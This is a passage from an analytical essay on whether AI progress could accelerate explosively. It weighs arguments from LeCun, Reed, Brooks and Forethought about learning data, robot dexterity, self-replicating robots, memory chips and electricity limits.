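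But these models learned from text written by people with bodies, and that text draws on centuries of people handling things and dealing with each other. That fits Chollet's view that civilisation stores much of human intelligence outside the brain. He seems to have underestimated how much of that store a machine could absorb in a few months.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still thinks text is not enough for AI to reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls language models "not a viable path" to it. In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is similar to all the text used to train a large language model. LeCun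 wants AI to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data so that it can predict the consequences of actions.

LeCun's comparison counts bytes rather than useful information, and most of what a child sees in one second repeats what it saw in the second before. People born blind also become just as intelligent without visual data, though they still have touch and hearing. His argument is more convincing for physical skills than for mathematics. It also concerns data rather than bodies, since a system can learn from video without a body.

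### Whether AI has to learn from the world

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) applies this to AI that improves itself inside a data centre. He accepts that AI companies may soon automate their own research, but he expects the resulting systems to get better at tests without getting much better at the tasks the tests are meant to measure, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

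Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that companies have nothing for it to practise most jobs on. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating, but hardly any complete records of negotiations. He compares training AI on such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the program itself. He thinks better learning methods would not solve the problem, because even a very efficient system can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

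Reed gives two reasons why simulated practice would not fill the gap. The first is that an AI in a data centre could not tell whether it was really improving at a skill without access to the real thing. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. The second reason, borrowed from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that markets bring out knowledge no central planner has. Nobody knows exactly what customers will want until they choose, so a simulator has nothing to copy. Reed says he spends weeks preparing for a twelve-hour board game, and his plans usually stop matching reality within about five minutes.

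The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes a similar view and writes of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI systems learn while doing jobs throughout the economy. He thinks AI companies' behaviour supports him, because they are paying to build particular skills into their models, which would be unnecessary if they expected the models to learn new jobs unaided. Reed cites Mechanize, a company where an engineer spends about a week making each practice task for AI, to correct one observed failure.

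If AI needed ten thousand such tasks, 200 engineers could build them in a year at a week each, and AI that was good at programming could presumably help. Mechanize's method would be too slow only if AI needed far more skills than that, or if engineers could not tell what counted as doing the job well.

AI could also gain experience quickly from use. A million copies working around the clock would accumulate more than 2,700 years of experience every day, and Patel has pointed out that copies of an AI can pool what they learn, which human workers cannot do. Running more copies produces more experience but doesn't shorten the wait for each result. A copy that fixes a customer's software finds out within minutes whether the repair worked, but even a million copies advising companies on five-year investments would have to wait five years for the outcomes.

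AI could also learn how to learn before it left the data centre, then pick up each new job quickly, as people do. Reed doubts that automated researchers could recognise a good learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. His argument is weak here because the test problems don't have to resemble later ones. Human brains evolved in a world without aircraft, yet people can learn to fly them, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Chollet. Researchers could also test a learning method on old business records by hiding the outcomes until the AI had made its decisions.

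Reed's argument also gives little reason to think the software feedback loop would stall, since he thinks AI can practise programming in a data centre. If he is right, AI could become superhuman at improving AI while remaining mediocre at running a company. Wide deployment doesn't have to be slow either, because many people already use AI. But they would have to let AI companies learn from their work, and Reed expects this to give bargaining power to businesses and governments that hold valuable data.

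### Human hands and robot hands

An AI that had learned everything it could from text, video and office work would still need someone to carry out its plans. Kelly's complaint that people confuse intelligence with work applies most directly here. At first, people could follow the AI's instructions, but human labour would limit how fast anything got built. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore assume robots that can do physical work as well as people can.

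The human hand is much more sensitive than any robot's. It has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* cites two robot hands with 17 and 94 touch sensors. Robot hands are also weaker. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, whereas NASA's Robonaut 2 can lift 9 and the five-fingered Shadow hand can lift 4.

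Brooks describes a demonstration by Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When she tried again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match and took four times as long. She could still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand.

Brooks wrote his 2025 essay because several companies were trying to teach humanoid robots manual skills largely from video of people at work. Tesla had its workers wear cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up, and Figure planned to train its robots on first-person video. Brooks objects that video shows where the fingers go but not what they feel or how hard they press.

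Both companies hope to repeat the success of language models. Brooks replies that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to put the data into a suitable form. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had turned language into symbols long before computers existed. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch. A group at MIT has begun working on this, using a robot hand attached to a glove to record what the robot's fingers touch while a person guides them.

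He also thinks the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses now into its next movement, but people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Robots have learned some useful skills despite these problems. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, explains that a person typically guides a robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and a neural network then learns to imitate the movements. This works for folding towels, where a simple pinch is enough and an error of one to three centimetres does little harm. Holson has also proposed testing robots on fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old could do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

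Practice on real robots helps too. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had folded laundry in people's homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. Letting them practise, with a person correcting some of their mistakes, roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Such improvements matter most in long jobs. A robot with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step will complete a 20-step job without an error only 36 per cent of the time. Halving its failure rate at each step raises that to 60 per cent, which is still too low for a factory that runs without people.

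Brooks expects the dexterity of deployed robots to improve a lot but predicts that it will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. In January 2026 he also wrote that humanoid robots ran for only minutes on a battery, could not get up after a fall and were unsafe to stand near when they walked. The only ones he had seen in person handling objects were controlled by a human operator. He expects specialised machines, such as suction grippers for parcels, to do better.

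Like Kurzweil, Brooks grades his own predictions. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why anyone would need them once humanoids arrive. But some people who sell humanoids agree with him about the current state of the machines, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that many leaders of robotics companies considered them overhyped.

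One reader of the Inference Magazine article argued that sensitive hands may matter less than Brooks thinks. People can do many household jobs by remotely controlling an ordinary robot after a few hours of practice, and a sufficiently intelligent AI should be able to control it at least as well. Johansson's demonstration partly supports this, because the woman did eventually light the match. A robot working nonstop at a quarter of human speed would still do six hours of human work a day. Poor hands would make many jobs slower and rule out others, such as supporting a frail person in the bath.

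Better robot hands require physical research. ARIA is funding new kinds of electronic skin, artificial muscles that could replace motors in the fingers, and ways to use fewer gearboxes. An AI could suggest materials and layouts for these parts, but somebody would still have to use an electronic skin hard for a month to find out whether it lasts that long. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. His estimate is based on human researchers, and AI might shorten that time considerably by reducing the number of prototypes that fail.

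### Three feedback loops

Forethought describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. One is the software loop that Eth and Davidson studied. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, doing the research that people now do at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, mine the raw materials and run the machines.

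| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress would accelerate | Possible gain in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and make enough new chips | 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

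The percentages are rough judgements about each loop once AI does all the work in it, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. "Effective computing" counts better software as extra hardware, so a program that does the same job with half the computation doubles effective computing.

Forethought considers the slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, the most likely to accelerate. Software research has diminishing returns, but building robots may not, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as materials don't run out. If they also improve robot designs, their output more than doubles. Forethought acknowledges that scarce materials could take ever more work to extract, but notes that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

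Forethought expects the loops to start in the order shown in the table. Software is likely to come first because AI companies can automate their own work most easily, and chip production is likely to come last because it requires advanced robots. If the software loop faded out, the other two could still cause a slower intelligence explosion. Forethought gives a 75 per cent chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate progress, and a 90 per cent chance that all three would. In one of its scenarios, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

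The possible gains are estimates of how far each loop could go before approaching physical limits. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI as capable as a top human expert takes 10²⁹ computations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement, and Forethought guesses that software could then improve by another factor of ten million. Chips of the present kind could improve about a hundredfold, but the full millionfold gain would require hardware close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use. If robots could also capture all the Sun's energy from space, production could grow by a further factor of a billion.

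Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the Singularity counts raw computing power, so better software can't help meet it. He expected yearly production of computing power to rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. If chip technology can improve only a millionfold, factories would also have to make about a thousand times as many chips. With only a hundredfold improvement, they would have to make ten million times as many, far beyond Forethought's limit for production on Earth. The billionfold rise may therefore be physically possible, but only with new kinds of chips and a vast expansion of factories, both within about fifteen years.

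### Robots that build robots

Suppose a million robots exist in 2035, can do every job involved in making more robots, and double in number each year. After ten doublings, in 2045, there would be about a billion. In the last year they would build around 500 million, more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world's factories now make annually. Doubling every six months would bring the total to a billion by 2040, while doubling every five years would bring it to only four million by 2045.

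The doubling time therefore matters far more than the number of robots at the start, but nobody has measured it, because no robots can yet build robots without people. Rockets give a rough idea of how quickly a complicated machine can spread today. Total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38 per cent a year, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology. If robots multiplied at that rate, they would double about every 26 months, and a million would become 25 million in ten years.

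Robots that worked faster than people might do better, but they would still have to wait for factories. Let *a* be the number of new robots that one robot's work can produce in a year, and *L* the delay in years before that work results in finished robots. If the number of robots grows at a steady rate *g*, then

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

and the number doubles every 0.69/*g* years. The table gives the doubling times if robots never wear out.

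| New robots per robot per year | No delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 20 | 13 days | 6 months |

Making robots ten times more productive makes them multiply ten times faster if there is no delay, but only a little over twice as fast if there is a two-year delay. Getting much below six months would require building factories faster, perhaps with new construction methods or smaller factories. Forethought expects AI to shorten all of these delays during an intelligence explosion, but doesn't estimate by how much.

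Brooks's forecast would leave little time for any of this before 2045. If robots with good enough hands arrived in 2036 and doubled in number every 14 months, there would be about 200 times as many by 2045. That would be enough to transform manufacturing if the first generation numbered in the millions, but not in the thousands.

### Memory chips and electricity

Robots and data centres also need parts that are already scarce. In December 2025 Micron, one of three companies that make nearly all the high-speed memory for AI chips, said it had already sold all its 2026 output. It expected its new factory in Idaho to begin production in mid-2027. An AI might design a chip that needs less memory, and software companies could adopt programs that use less of it within weeks. But neither change would get the Idaho factory built sooner, and robots can't help build the next one until they can do construction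 work.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's argument about bottlenecks by saying that intelligent people keep finding ways around them, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when wheat was scarce in 1200. That is a good reason to doubt that any particular shortage will be permanent. But economies often took decades to get around past shortages, so a shortage could still slow progress over the next few years.

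Electricity would not hold back the first robots. If each used an average of 500 watts, a million would need about as much power as one medium-sized power station produces. A billion would use roughly a seventh of the electricity the world now generates. Electricity would limit computing much sooner. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. At the same efficiency, a little over six doublings of computing would take data centres' use to the world's entire 2024 total.

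Forethought estimates that chip production could grow 100,000 times, or about 17 doublings. Starting from today's data centres, that growth would require more than a thousand times the world's present electricity supply if chips became no more efficient. Sunlight could provide that much, but someone would have to build the solar panels and the grid first. The International Energy Agency expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, which means their electricity use would double roughly every five years. At that rate, it would reach the world's present electricity supply in about 30 years, though more efficient chips would let computing grow faster than the power it uses.
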